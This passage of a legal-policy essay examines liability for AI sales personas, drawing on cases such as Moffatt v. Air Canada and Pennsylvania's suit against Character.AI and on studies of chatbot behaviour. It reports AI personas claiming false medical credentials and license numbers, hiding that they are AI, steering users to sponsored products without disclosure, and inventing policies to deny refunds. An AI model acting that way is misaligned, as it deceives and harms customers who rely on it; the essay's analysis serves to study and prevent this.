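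Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. To win, a customer must show that the seller owed them a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found that the airline owed Moffatt this duty because it was selling them a service, and that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot's link to the bereavement page didn't help Air Canada, which couldn't explain why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt's behavior also fit their account that they wouldn't have paid full fare for a last-minute flight.

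With bereavement fares the two flights would have cost $979.48, so the damages were $650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

The Moffatt decision doesn't bind any court. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and Hedley (2024), in a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and there was no oral hearing. Air Canada's contractual defense failed because the airline never produced the relevant part of the contract. Whether a clearly written term would have protected it remains open.

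Two other gaps in the ruling matter more for a persona like Dr. Nora. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so a person may well have written the wrong answer in advance. Sookman (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law, which dealt with pre-programmed tools. The ruling therefore doesn't test the argument that a model is unpredictable. The claim also depended on negligence. Rivers mentions no evidence that Air Canada had tested its chatbot. A company that had tested thoroughly and fixed errors quickly could defend itself against a customer's negligence claim by arguing that it had been careful, but that wouldn't be a defense to an FTC case under Section 5.

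### Rulings that went the other way

AI companies have since won at least two cases over false answers. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI over a ChatGPT answer to a journalist that described an unrelated lawsuit as accusing Walters of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia state judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, soon established that the story was false, and never published it. Walters had shown no loss, and the judge declined to find OpenAI negligent merely for releasing a model that sometimes produces false information.

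The other case, from the Hangzhou Internet Court in China, became public in January 2026. A user asked a chatbot about a university campus, got a wrong answer and objected. The chatbot insisted it was right and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The user sued the company behind the chatbot for a smaller sum and lost. The court held that an AI system can't make a binding promise itself, that the chatbot hadn't made this one on the company's behalf, and that the company had met its duty of care through warnings and technical measures.

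In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court in Germany issued an interim order against xAI over a false claim by its chatbot Grok. Grok had posted from its own account on the social network X that taxpayers' money funded the campaign group Campact. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement.

The Georgia and Hangzhou rulings can be reconciled with *Moffatt* because the facts differ. In both, the user asked a general-purpose assistant about somebody else's affairs, and the assistant's maker had no special knowledge of the subject and nothing to sell in connection with it. Moffatt asked Air Canada about its own fares, and the airline knew the right answer. A brand is in Air Canada's position when a customer asks its chat persona about a product's dose, price or refund policy.

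The blood thinner question is different because the brand may not know the answer either, but that doesn't excuse it. An advertiser needs evidence before it makes a health claim, so a brand that doesn't know whether its capsules are safe to take with a drug shouldn't let its persona say they are.

Promises raise a separate problem. In December 2023 a customer got a California car dealership's chatbot to "agree" to sell a new Chevrolet for one dollar, and the dealership didn't honor it. Nearly every US state has adopted a uniform law under which software can form a contract even if no human reviewed what it did, so the dealership couldn't have relied only on the argument that no salesperson was involved. A better defense would have been that nobody could reasonably have taken the offer seriously. If Dr. Nora promised a customer a 60-day refund when the policy is 30 days, the customer would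 have a much stronger claim.

### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

The most important American case about a persona's own words concerns a character that claimed to be a doctor. On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies for practicing medicine without a license. The company owns Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, most of them made by other users, and charges $9.99 a month for a premium version.

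The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told Emilie that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked if she could assess whether medication would help, she answered that it was "within my remit as a Doctor". She said she had studied at Imperial College London and was registered in Britain. When he asked whether she was also licensed in Pennsylvania, she said yes and gave an invalid license number.

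Pennsylvania relies on its Medical Practice Act, which bans practicing medicine, or attempting to offer to practice it, without a license. The state doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed. It said in its announcement that it wanted a court order to stop the conduct immediately. Brown, in *No AI Law, No Problem*, argues that licensing and consumer protection laws probably apply to AI tools as they do to people, so enforcers don't need to wait for new statutes.

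The transcript is good evidence of what the model would say when asked about a license. It is weaker evidence that the public was deceived, because the investigator knew he was talking to a chatbot and steered the conversation toward the false answer. Emilie had about 45,500 interactions by mid-April, but that figure doesn't show how many people were involved, or how many wanted treatment rather than a story. The behavior extends beyond one company. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) reports that characters on five other companion and role-play sites, including Replika and Talkie, also gave a reporter false Pennsylvania license numbers when prompted.

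According to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026), Character Technologies says that users create its characters, that the characters are fictional, and that disclaimers in every chat tell people so and warn them not to rely on a character for professional advice. Dechert, a law firm, confirms that a user created Emilie. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026) notes that the state sued despite the disclaimers and suggests that regulators may look past standard warnings.

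Cohen, a lawyer, told TechTarget that the company would probably also cite Section 230. That defense would require the court to decide who created the falsehood. A user described Emilie as a psychiatrist, but according to the state, the company's model generated the claim that she had a Pennsylvania license and the made-up license number.

In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's summary of the court dockets, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, including one under Florida's law on deceptive trade practices. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as missing age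 checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties settled, and the case ended in October 2026 without a final decision on either question.

As of early December 2026, no ruling had been reported in the Pennsylvania case. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company but generally not a government's action to enforce its regulatory powers, so the state can probably still pursue its injunction.

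The more practical question is who would have to obey it. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, at just over $32 million. The bankruptcy court was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8. In October, a coalition of state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, told the court what they would want from any buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that their conditions include removing characters that present themselves as doctors, therapists or attorneys, and ending misleading claims about whether characters are human. If the buyer accepted those terms, Pennsylvania would get much of what it sued for, but without a judgment that anyone could cite against a supplement brand.

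### Why a sales persona is easier to pin on its owner

Character.AI and the supplement brand both run a "doctor" whose replies come from a language model, but it is much harder for the brand to deny responsibility.

The clearest difference between the brand and Character.AI is control. Users have created more than 18 million characters on Character.AI, and the company can say with some justification that it hadn't read Emilie's description. The brand has only one character, chose her title, coat and standing instructions, and can read all her conversations. Section 230 would give the brand little protection, since it helped create Dr. Nora. The brand might argue that the vendor's model is "another" source of information, but it would have to account for the instructions it gave that model.

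Customers also come to a brand persona for a different reason than users come to a role-play app. Someone who picks a psychiatrist character on a role-play app may want to act out a scene, and a character that kept breaking role would do that badly. A shopper with sore knees wants information about capsules. Character Technologies can tell users to treat everything a character says as fiction and still have a product to sell. If the brand put the same notice above its chat window, it would be telling customers not to believe its sales pitch.

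Finally, the brand uses its persona to sell. American courts give commercial speech less constitutional protection than other speech, and give misleading commercial speech none. The question Conway left open, whether chatbot output is speech, therefore hardly matters to a company that sells capsules, though it matters a great deal to one whose product is the conversation itself.

None of this makes the brand guilty of practicing medicine. Stating the dose on the label isn't practice, but telling a particular customer that the capsules are safe with the drug they take comes much closer, particularly from a character called "Dr." Since January 2026, California's licensing boards have been able to act against companies that develop or deploy an AI system whose advertising or functions use terms that falsely imply a health care license. Under that text, the name "Dr. Nora" would expose the brand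 to action even if the persona never answered a question.

### Dr. Nora, one reply at a time

A script shows whether a scripted character is an endorser or only the company's spokesperson, but a conversational persona can change from one to the other within a single chat. Suppose the brand removes the story about Dr. Nora's knees from her instructions and tells the model to stick to product facts. When she describes the ingredients, she is close to a spokesperson. If a customer then asks, "Do you take them yourself?" and the model replies, "Every morning!", she becomes closer to an endorser because she is claiming to use the product.

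Dr. Nora's reply is an endorsement if customers would take it as her own experience. It is also false, and the brand is liable under the Guides whether or not it knew. A customer who has just read that Dr. Nora is software may not believe that she swallows capsules, which would weaken the case, but the brand can't count on every customer having read that. The brand would do better to instruct the model to answer that it is a program and doesn't take anything.

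For most purposes, it doesn't matter whether a reply to one person counts as advertising. Section 5 covers deceptive "acts or practices", and the FTC has long treated false oral statements by salespeople as deceptive. The Guides define an endorsement to include any "advertising, marketing, or promotional message". In Europe, the case of the cable customer in Hungary established that one wrong answer to one person can be a misleading practice.

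The number of customers does affect who is likely to sue. The FTC must believe that a case would serve the public interest, and a case over a single reply rarely would. Competitors who sue for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act must show "commercial advertising or promotion", which courts generally take to mean a message that reached a good part of the market. A rival supplement maker could make a much stronger case from a log in which Dr. Nora gave 4,000 people the same false answer than from one conversation. Chat logs make such a pattern far easier to prove than it would be with a clerk, whose remarks usually go unrecorded.

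There are also fewer likely defendants when the persona replies in a chat window. The agency that invented Dr. Nora knew what its video said, but it may have left before the brand connected her to a language model, and an intermediary is liable only for what it knew or should have known. The company that supplies the model sells a general tool and hasn't seen the question about blood thinners. The means and instrumentalities doctrine is unlikely to apply to it unless someone alerts it to a pattern of misleading replies. That leaves the brand as the likely defendant. Alston & Bird (2026) expect "contractual and indemnity disputes" between AI vendors and their business customers. An indemnity clause can shift the cost from the brand to its vendor, but it doesn't give the brand a defense against a customer or a regulator.

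### When a disclaimer helps

The rulings so far suggest that a warning works when it changes what the person believes. The journalist in the *Walters* case read the warnings, doubted the answer and checked it. Moffatt had a link to the right policy but didn't open it, and Rivers saw no reason they should have.

"AI can make mistakes, so check important information" is weak protection for a brand because a customer who asks on the manufacturer's own website is already checking. There is usually no better source for a refund policy or a dose, and a company that has the correct figure in its files is poorly placed to tell customers to look elsewhere. The advertising law rule that a disclosure can't contradict a claim also applies to chat. If Dr. Nora says the capsules are safe with warfarin, a line saying her answers may be inaccurate takes back the entire claim.

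The disclaimer "This is not medical advice" has the same weakness when medical advice follows it. The Pennsylvania case could produce the first ruling on this, because the state sued Character Technologies even though the company says it put warnings in every chat. A court could accept those warnings and still reject similar ones from a brand, because people on a role-play site have more reason to expect fiction than a brand's customers do.

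A disclaimer is more useful when the persona keeps to the limit it describes. Suppose the window reads "I can tell you about ingredients, orders and returns. For questions about other medicines, ask a pharmacist", and the model does refer those questions to a pharmacist. Customers then have no false answer to rely on, and if the model does give one, the brand can show that it took care. The warning is also more likely to work if it appears with the answer about blood thinners than if the customer scrolled past it ten minutes earlier.

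Whether a warning protects the company also depends on the kind of claim. A customer who sues for negligent misrepresentation must have reasonably relied on the answer, so a prominent and specific warning can defeat the claim. The FTC needs to show only that the answer was likely to mislead a significant minority of customers, and the fact that one careful reader heeded the warning is little evidence that others weren't misled.

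### Laws that make sales bots identify themselves

California, Utah and Maine each have a law on bots that deal with customers, but the laws differ enough that Dr. Nora's brand could break one and comply with the other two.

| | California | Utah | Maine |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | July 2019 | May 2024, narrowed in May 2025 | September 2025 |
| When the seller must disclose | When it would otherwise be using a bot to deceive people into buying | When a customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with AI | When a reasonable consumer could be misled into thinking they are dealing with a human |
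| Must the state prove intent? | Yes | No | No |

California's law is the hardest to break. A seller violates it only if they intend to hide that the bot is artificial, to knowingly deceive customers about the content of the message, and to encourage a purchase. A brand that gave its persona a human face without much thought might not meet those conditions. The law also defines a bot as an automated online "account", which fits a fake profile on a social network better than a chat window on a company's own site. Clearly disclosing that the persona is a bot removes liability under this law.

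Utah's legislature narrowed the state's disclosure rule for licensed occupations in 2025. People who provide services in a licensed occupation must now disclose AI unprompted only in "high-risk" interactions, such as when the AI collects health information and gives medical advice that someone could rely on for an important decision. A supplement brand isn't a licensed practitioner, so it probably has to disclose that Dr. Nora is an AI only if a customer asks. A business that discloses the AI at the start of the conversation and throughout it has a safe harbor from penalties under these disclosure rules.

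Maine's law is the closest to ordinary deception law. Its test is what a reasonable consumer might believe, and breaking it violates the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act. Dr. Nora would need a clear notice there because she has a human name, portrait and title. The same notice, if suitably placed, would also largely satisfy Article 50 of the EU's AI Act.

These laws govern what customers know about who or what is answering them, not whether the answers are true. A less noticed part of Utah's law bears most directly on responsibility. A business accused of breaking the state's consumer protection statutes can't defend itself on the ground that generative AI made the offending statement or committed the offending act. Utah's legislators explicitly rejected the "company did not write it" defense about two years before Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies. Other states would have to reach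 that result by interpreting older laws, as Pennsylvania is asking its court to do.

### Paid recommendations inside a general assistant

A customer may never visit the brand's website or talk to its persona. They may instead ask a general assistant such as ChatGPT what to take for sore knees, and the assistant may name the capsules. People are likely to assume that the assistant has no stake in the answer, so they are deceived if the brand has paid for the mention.

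In 2013, FTC staff wrote to search companies that they must clearly distinguish paid results from ordinary ones, even as search took new forms. For example, a voice service that answered a request for a restaurant with a paid result should disclose the payment aloud, at a volume and pace people could follow. In a 2023 blog post, staff applied the same principle to generative AI, saying people should know if an answer steers them to a product because of a commercial relationship. These are staff views, not rules, but they follow from the ordinary law on disguised advertising.

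How much the assistant has to disclose depends on what the seller pays for. An advertisement in its own box below the answer needs a label such as "Sponsored". OpenAI took this approach when it announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, and said the advertisements would be separate from the answers and wouldn't influence them. If the assistant's operator earns a commission when the user buys, the assistant needs to disclose that beside the recommendation, and a sentence in the terms of service would not be enough.

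The most serious case is a payment that changes the assistant's answer. In the FTC's example, a headphone site ranked products by how much their makers paid. This suggests that no label would make it acceptable for an assistant to claim to pick the best joint supplement while the top place is for sale. The supplement could honestly be presented as a paid suggestion, but not as the assistant's own judgment. The EU's blacklist of unfair practices also bars traders from giving search results without clearly disclosing any payment for a higher ranking. A regulator would still have to argue that a chatbot's paragraph counts as "search results", which is plausible when somebody has asked it to find a product.

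Both the assistant's operator and the brand could be responsible for a bad paid recommendation. The operator is responsible for hiding the payment. The brand, as the advertiser, is responsible for that too, and for unsupported claims in the recommendation. If the assistant adds that the capsules "rebuild cartilage", the brand can't escape responsibility by showing that it paid only for a mention. The operator would also have difficulty relying on Section 230, because its model wrote the claim. Judge Seeborg declined to apply Section 230 in *Bouck* because Meta's advertising tool had done the same.

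## Whether a company can foresee and prevent what its persona says

Whether anyone could have foreseen a persona's false claim matters little to the FTC's case against the brand, but it can decide a customer's negligence claim or the liability of an agency that helped set up the chat. The defendant may argue that nobody can predict what a language model will write. Experiments with models acting as sellers suggest that many kinds of error are predictable, even if the particular sentences are not.

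### From the customer's question to the reply

Suppose a customer asks Dr. Nora, the invented physician in the supplement brand's chat window, whether the joint capsules are safe to take with the blood thinner warfarin. The brand chose or wrote most of the components that affect the answer.

1. A base model, which a vendor has trained on a vast amount of text, writes the reply. It can produce a fluent answer about warfarin even if the brand has no data on the subject.
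2. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The brand uses it to set the persona's name, manner and duties, and may also use it to tell the model what to promote.
3. Software looks up product data and passes it to the model along with the customer's question.
4. A filter, if the brand has one, checks the draft reply and can block or replace it.
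5. The software saves the exchange in a log. The company can search the logs for errors, or use them to train the model on conversations that ended in a sale.

If the product data doesn't cover warfarin, the model may invent an answer about it. If the data is wrong or out of date, the model may repeat the brand's mistake. Instructions in the system prompt to persuade customers can lead the model to leave out inconvenient facts. Training the model on sales rewards whatever convinced people to buy, true or not.

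### Personas that claim a human past

A brand that gives its persona a profession should expect the model to make up professional experience to match. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked sixteen open-weight (publicly downloadable) models from seven developers, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, four questions about their expertise, such as how they had acquired their knowledge. The models acknowledged being AI in more than 99% of their answers when they had no persona or a plain "AI assistant" persona, but in only 36.2% when they had a professional persona.

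The neurosurgeon persona had the lowest rate, at 24.0% overall and 3.8% for the first question. In one conversation, the model described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

None of Diep's four questions was directly about whether the speaker was an AI, so the results don't show how often a model would lie if asked outright. But the system prompt presented the neurosurgeon as renowned, with 25 years of experience, and a company that wrote such a prompt could hardly be surprised by the invented residency. Anyone at the supplement brand could check for the same problem by asking Dr. Nora where she trained.

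*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in text, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi K2 Thinking, with direct questions such as "Are you a human?" Most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time when the system prompt described a helpful assistant, but less than half the time when it described a 20-year-old woman called Jane. When the prompt also told them not to say they were AI, every model's disclosure rate fell below 1.5%.

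The wording of an instruction can greatly affect how often a persona discloses that it is AI. When Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon prompt, disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%, while "Always prioritize honesty" raised it only to 26.2%. The effect of the better instruction varied widely between models, from an 8-point fall to a rise of almost 90 points. Gausen and colleagues found that a line requiring disclosure did little when the rest of the prompt told the model to hide that it was AI; disclosure stayed below 25%. Removing Dr. Nora's human biography would be safer for the brand than adding a sentence about honesty to it.

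### Instructions to favor a product

A mild request to favor one seller can greatly change a model's recommendations. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, set up 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt suggested, but didn't require, prioritizing airlines that paid the site a commission. Customers could choose a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price. Eighteen of the models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%.

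In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a particular flight that wasn't sponsored. Models often mentioned a sponsored alternative, and on average 65% of those replies didn't disclose the sponsorship. Claude Opus 4.5, which had done comparatively well in the first experiment, almost never disclosed it. A company that tests a model for only one kind of bias could easily miss another.

Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the price, duration or stops of either flight. The models had the correct details, which probably helped. They misled customers mainly through what they recommended and omitted. A company that checks its persona's replies only for false statements won't catch such omissions.

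*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with ten open-weight models, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The most worrying result for a supplement brand comes from a test involving a harmful product, in which the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders and the customer described being in financial distress. The open-weight models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. If a system prompt tells Dr. Nora to promote the capsules, the brand can't assume that she will stop when a customer mentions warfarin.

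People are also easy to steer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 Americans who read ebooks choose a book from a catalog of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2. The researchers secretly marked a random one in five books as sponsored, so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

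| What readers used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

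The difference between the persuasive chatbot with labels and the one without was too small to rule out chance. The five models did about equally well and seldom invented facts about the sponsored books. The tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats about the other books and describing those books flatly. A persona on a brand's own website could use the same tactics against a competitor's capsules.

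Salvi and colleagues didn't show that the readers ended up worse off. Readers who had talked to the persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as the others when offered a dollar instead. A book is also a much less risky purchase than a supplement. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cautions against treating the product a model selects as a measure of what the customer gains.

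Disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade may work better than a "Sponsored" label. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that this disclosure made the chatbot less persuasive. Of the participants who saw no label, 98% recognized that they had talked to an AI, so a label identifying it as one would have told them little. The finding on intent is hard to reconcile fully with the ebook experiment, in which readers who saw labels were also warned that the chatbot would promote some products.

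### When the company has a reason to deny a claim

A company might reasonably be forgiven for some false answers that come from ignorance. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested for a worse failure, in which models identify the right answer and still deny customers what they are owed. The 18 models included Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These are newer than the models in the sponsorship studies, though companies have released stronger ones since.

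The researchers first gave each model a customer's record and the relevant policy, and asked a neutral question, such as whether the customer was entitled to a refund to the original payment method. They scored a model on a case only if it answered this question correctly. The model then played a customer-service agent with a private business reason to deny the refund, but no instruction to lie, while another model played the customer. The cases covered eight areas, including airline refunds, subscription cancellations and health insurance claims.

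Some models rarely made false claims under this pressure, while others did so in several of the eight areas. Explicitly telling the agent to deny the claim and give a false explanation substantially increased deception in most models. In five areas, agents most often deceived by making up a policy, such as a rule against refunding opened packages. If Dr. Nora refused a valid refund this way, the brand couldn't blame missing data, because the correct policy would be in its files.

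*DecepEval* (2026) suggests that a vendor's general test scores are a poor substitute for testing the finished persona. It compared nine frontier models under neutral conditions and under conditions that encouraged deception. Encouragement increased deception in all nine, and rates were highest in long interactions. Some models that had seemed honest under neutral conditions became so much more deceptive that the rankings reversed. Under encouragement, deception was also more common in medical, legal and financial scenarios than in software tasks where a program could check the work. A supplement persona that holds long conversations about health and has a product to sell combines several of these risks.

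### Training on sales results

A company with thousands of chat logs may want to train its persona on the conversations that sold the most. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied the risks of this kind of training with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote competing sales pitches for electronics, based on Amazon product descriptions. GPT-4o mini then played 20 customers and chose between the pitches. One training method taught the model to imitate the pitch that most of the customers preferred. Another also taught it to predict the customers' comments.

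Both models misrepresented products more often after training, even though they had been instructed to stay truthful. Qwen's rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43% of pitches with the first method, and Llama's rose from 2.28% to 2.60% with the second. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, but the product description didn't mention silicone.

These increases are small in absolute terms. Across the 1,024 products in the test, misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 15 in one case and from about 23 to 27 in the other. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the 14% is Llama's relative increase from 2.28% to 2.60%. Qwen's misrepresentation rose most under a method that barely improved its sales, so the experiment doesn't establish that false claims won customers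 over.

The rate of misrepresentation before sales training may matter more to a careful company than the increases after it. Before that training, the models misrepresented 1% to 2% of products even with the product description available. At those rates, a persona that pitched to 10,000 customers would mislead roughly 90 to 230 of them. Stronger models may do better, but a company has no reason to assume the rate is zero.

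Rewarding persuasion alone can have much larger effects. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B only to change a listener's beliefs. After 100 training steps, the rate of false information was 0.73 with a neutral listener and nearly 1.0 with a stubborn one. The larger model's count of fabricated claims more than doubled.

In the customer-service study, by contrast, rewarding models for serving the company's interests didn't increase deception by more than could be noise. The effect of commercial training therefore seems to depend on what the company rewards. A company that rewards only sales should expect more false claims unless its own measurements show otherwise.

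### Where simulated customers mislead

Some of these experiments, including El and Zou's, used a model to play the customer, and a company may do the same because real testers are slow and expensive. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment.

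Chen stopped real conversations at several points, gave a model everything said so far, and had it write the customer's next message. Another model then classified both the real message and the simulated one. The simulation was accurate for people who went on to buy. But people who didn't buy showed resistance in 25.1% of their real messages and only 13.5% of the simulated ones. Their simulated versions were nearly twice as likely as they were to be weighing a purchase. Real customers said they were busy and stopped replying, while simulated ones asked about the price. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest didn't solve the problem.

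In Chen's data, 75% of simulated customers were considering the purchase after a sales pitch, compared with 45% of real ones. A company that trains its persona on simulated customers may therefore overestimate how well pressure works. The data comes from one company in one market, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

Testing with simulated customers could also make a persona look more honest than it is. In the persuasion experiment, stubborn listeners drew out the most false information, and Chen found that simulated customers are less resistant than real ones. Such tests may therefore include too few of the conversations in which the persona is most likely to make things up. No study has directly tested whether this happens, but a company can reduce the risk by having some people play skeptical customers.

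Simulations are still useful. When El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, people preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the prediction from simulated customers. But these people only compared descriptions, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize a seller for making things up.

### What the safeguards achieve

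The simplest precaution is to restrict the persona to claims the company has approved. The closest evidence comes from the ebook experiment, in which readers chose sponsored books 26.8% of the time with a neutral chatbot that used the books' original descriptions, and 61.2% of the time with a persuasive one. The experiment measured how much the chatbots steered readers' choices, not whether they made false claims, so it doesn't show how many errors approved text would prevent. Approved text should make invented claims much rarer, but the software can still retrieve the wrong passage, and an approved claim can be false.

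Telling the model to put the customer first is less reliable. When Wu and colleagues tried this, many models recommended the expensive flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, frequently more than 90% of the time, even when told to act only in the customer's interest. A request from the customer worked much better. When Maier and colleagues had the user first ask for a neutral comparison table, the open-weight models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. A company could have its persona start with such a table, though the study didn't test that.

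A filter can check replies before customers see them. Gausen and colleagues recommend filters that detect questions about whether the speaker is human and correct evasive answers, but they didn't measure how well this works, and they warn that users can trick filters. Filters should be most dependable for claims that software can compare with a record, such as a price, a dose or a refund period. A filter can't confirm that the capsules are safe with warfarin unless the brand has evidence, but it can block the answer and refer the customer to a pharmacist.

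Test conversations can reveal many problems before launch, but the tests themselves can fail. Maier and colleagues used a model to grade the replies, and their first attempt found that models recommended the sponsored flight only 4.7% of the time, whereas the original study implied about 65% for GPT-3.5. The grading model had reached its word limit before giving a verdict, so the software had recorded every result as unclear. In another test, an error made models appear to hide sponsorship 3% of the time instead of about 96%. A company that trusted either figure would have launched a badly biased persona believing it had passed its tests. Somebody has to read a sample of the conversations and check the grades.

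Results can also go out of date. When Maier and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, well below the roughly 71% implied by the original study. They think OpenAI had most likely changed the model without changing its name. A future change could make the model's behavior worse instead of better.

Reviewing logs can catch errors that the tests missed, if the reviewers apply the right standard. *IB-RL* (2026) includes instructions for a model that audits car sales calls for deceptive fabrication. The paper sensibly tells the model not to relax its standards because the customer agreed to a follow-up, but it also tells the model not to flag a statement that the product data doesn't cover and nothing contradicts. An auditor following the second rule would pass Dr. Nora's answer about warfarin if the brand's files didn't mention the drug. Health claims require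 evidence, so a supplement brand needs its auditor to flag any that lack it.

Companies that train their own models can also train them for honesty, which significantly reduced deception under commercial pressure in the customer-service study. A company that rents a finished model usually has less control over its training, but it can compare several vendors' models with its own system prompt and choose the most honest one.

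### What a careful company should do

A company can easily foresee that a persona with a human biography will claim human experience, and that a persona told to promote a product will play down alternatives and omit unwelcome facts. It can also foresee that customers will ask about refunds, doses, side effects and other medicines, and that the persona may invent an answer if the product data doesn't provide one. Researchers had published evidence of most of these problems by mid-2026, so a company that launches a persona now would struggle to argue that they were unknown.

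The company can't predict which customer will get a false answer or exactly what that answer will be. Even thorough testing may miss rare errors. If 300 realistic test conversations produce no false answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a persona that holds 50,000 conversations a year would give about 500 false answers. Proper testing and log review would still help the company defend itself against a negligence claim.

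A reasonable duty to test and monitor would include the following:

- The company lists the claims it has evidence for and the questions the persona must refer elsewhere. It removes invented credentials and experiences from the system prompt.
- Before launch, it tests the finished persona with the same model, instructions and product data that customers will use. Testers ask the risky questions many times in different words, and some of them refuse to be persuaded.
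- It repeats the tests whenever it changes one of these components or the vendor updates the model.
- Staff regularly read a random sample of real conversations, plus a larger share of those about health, money or refunds. A random sample matters because customers who believed a false answer are unlikely to complain.
- If the company trains the persona on sales, it measures false claims before and after, and doesn't use the new version if they have increased.

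How much a company does to prevent misleading answers should depend on the harm they could cause. A persona that helps people choose a phone case needs far less testing than one that discusses blood thinners. A company running the second kind should also check replies before sending them and block any answer about drug interactions that it hasn't approved.

An agency or software vendor should have a narrower duty, based on what it controls. An agency that writes "renowned physician with 25 years of experience" into the system prompt should know what the model will do with it. A vendor that supplies only the base model can't test a prompt it has never seen, but it can tell customers when it changes the model and publish the errors it knows about.

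Monitoring also requires the company to act on what it finds. If the company finds in its logs that Dr. Nora has told customers the capsules are safe with warfarin, it should stop the persona from answering such questions that day and warn the customers it can identify. If it lets the persona keep answering them, it can no longer call the next false answer unforeseeable.

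## Whether existing law is enforced

A company that keeps running a persona after finding false answers in its logs is probably breaking the law, but it faces no penalty unless somebody brings a case. People who think existing law is enough therefore need examples of regulators, customers or competitors using it against sellers that invent endorsers. Few examples exist so far, and the closest American one involves AI-written comments rather than a generated face.

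### The Consumer Review Rule

The FTC used to have trouble getting money from companies that used fake endorsements. In 2019 it accused the skincare company Sunday Riley of having staff post fake reviews on the retailer Sephora's website, and the company settled without paying anything. Two years later, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court held that the FTC couldn't use its usual court procedure to recover customers' money, which further reduced the financial risk of a first offense under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

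The Consumer Review Rule was the FTC's answer for one group of practices. According to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026), the commissioners approved it 5-0 in August 2024, and it took effect on October 21 that year. The most relevant part is § 465.2. A business may not write, create or sell a review or testimonial that materially misrepresents any of three things:

- that the reviewer or testimonialist exists
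- that this person used the product or otherwise had experience with it
- what the experience was

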